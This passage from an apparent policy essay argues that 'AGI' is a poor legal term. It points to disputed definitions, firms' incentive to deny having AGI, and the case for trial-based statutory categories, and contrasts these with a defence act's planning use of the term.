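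Companies would also be reluctant to admit having AGI if that brought audits and possible fines, and under most definitions they could point to something their system still did badly. A court would then have to choose among definitions researchers have failed to reconcile, and the defendant would hold much of the evidence. The government might also change the terms it uses, as it did when an executive order made the Census Bureau ask businesses about "Super Intelligence".

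Legislators could solve some of this by writing their own exact definition, based on independent trials that compare AI systems with skilled workers. Such a rule might catch broad systems that pass every narrow safety test. But the duty would then depend on the trials, and the law could just as well call a qualifying system a "category 4 system". The term "AGI" would only add the risk that people read its other meanings into the statute.

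The defence act's use of the term is easier to justify because the act requires officials to consider a possibility, and they are free to consider several versions of it. A planning committee can prepare separate responses to a secret system, a product on general sale and widespread unemployment. A company that faces a fine, however, needs to know which of these events would make it liable.
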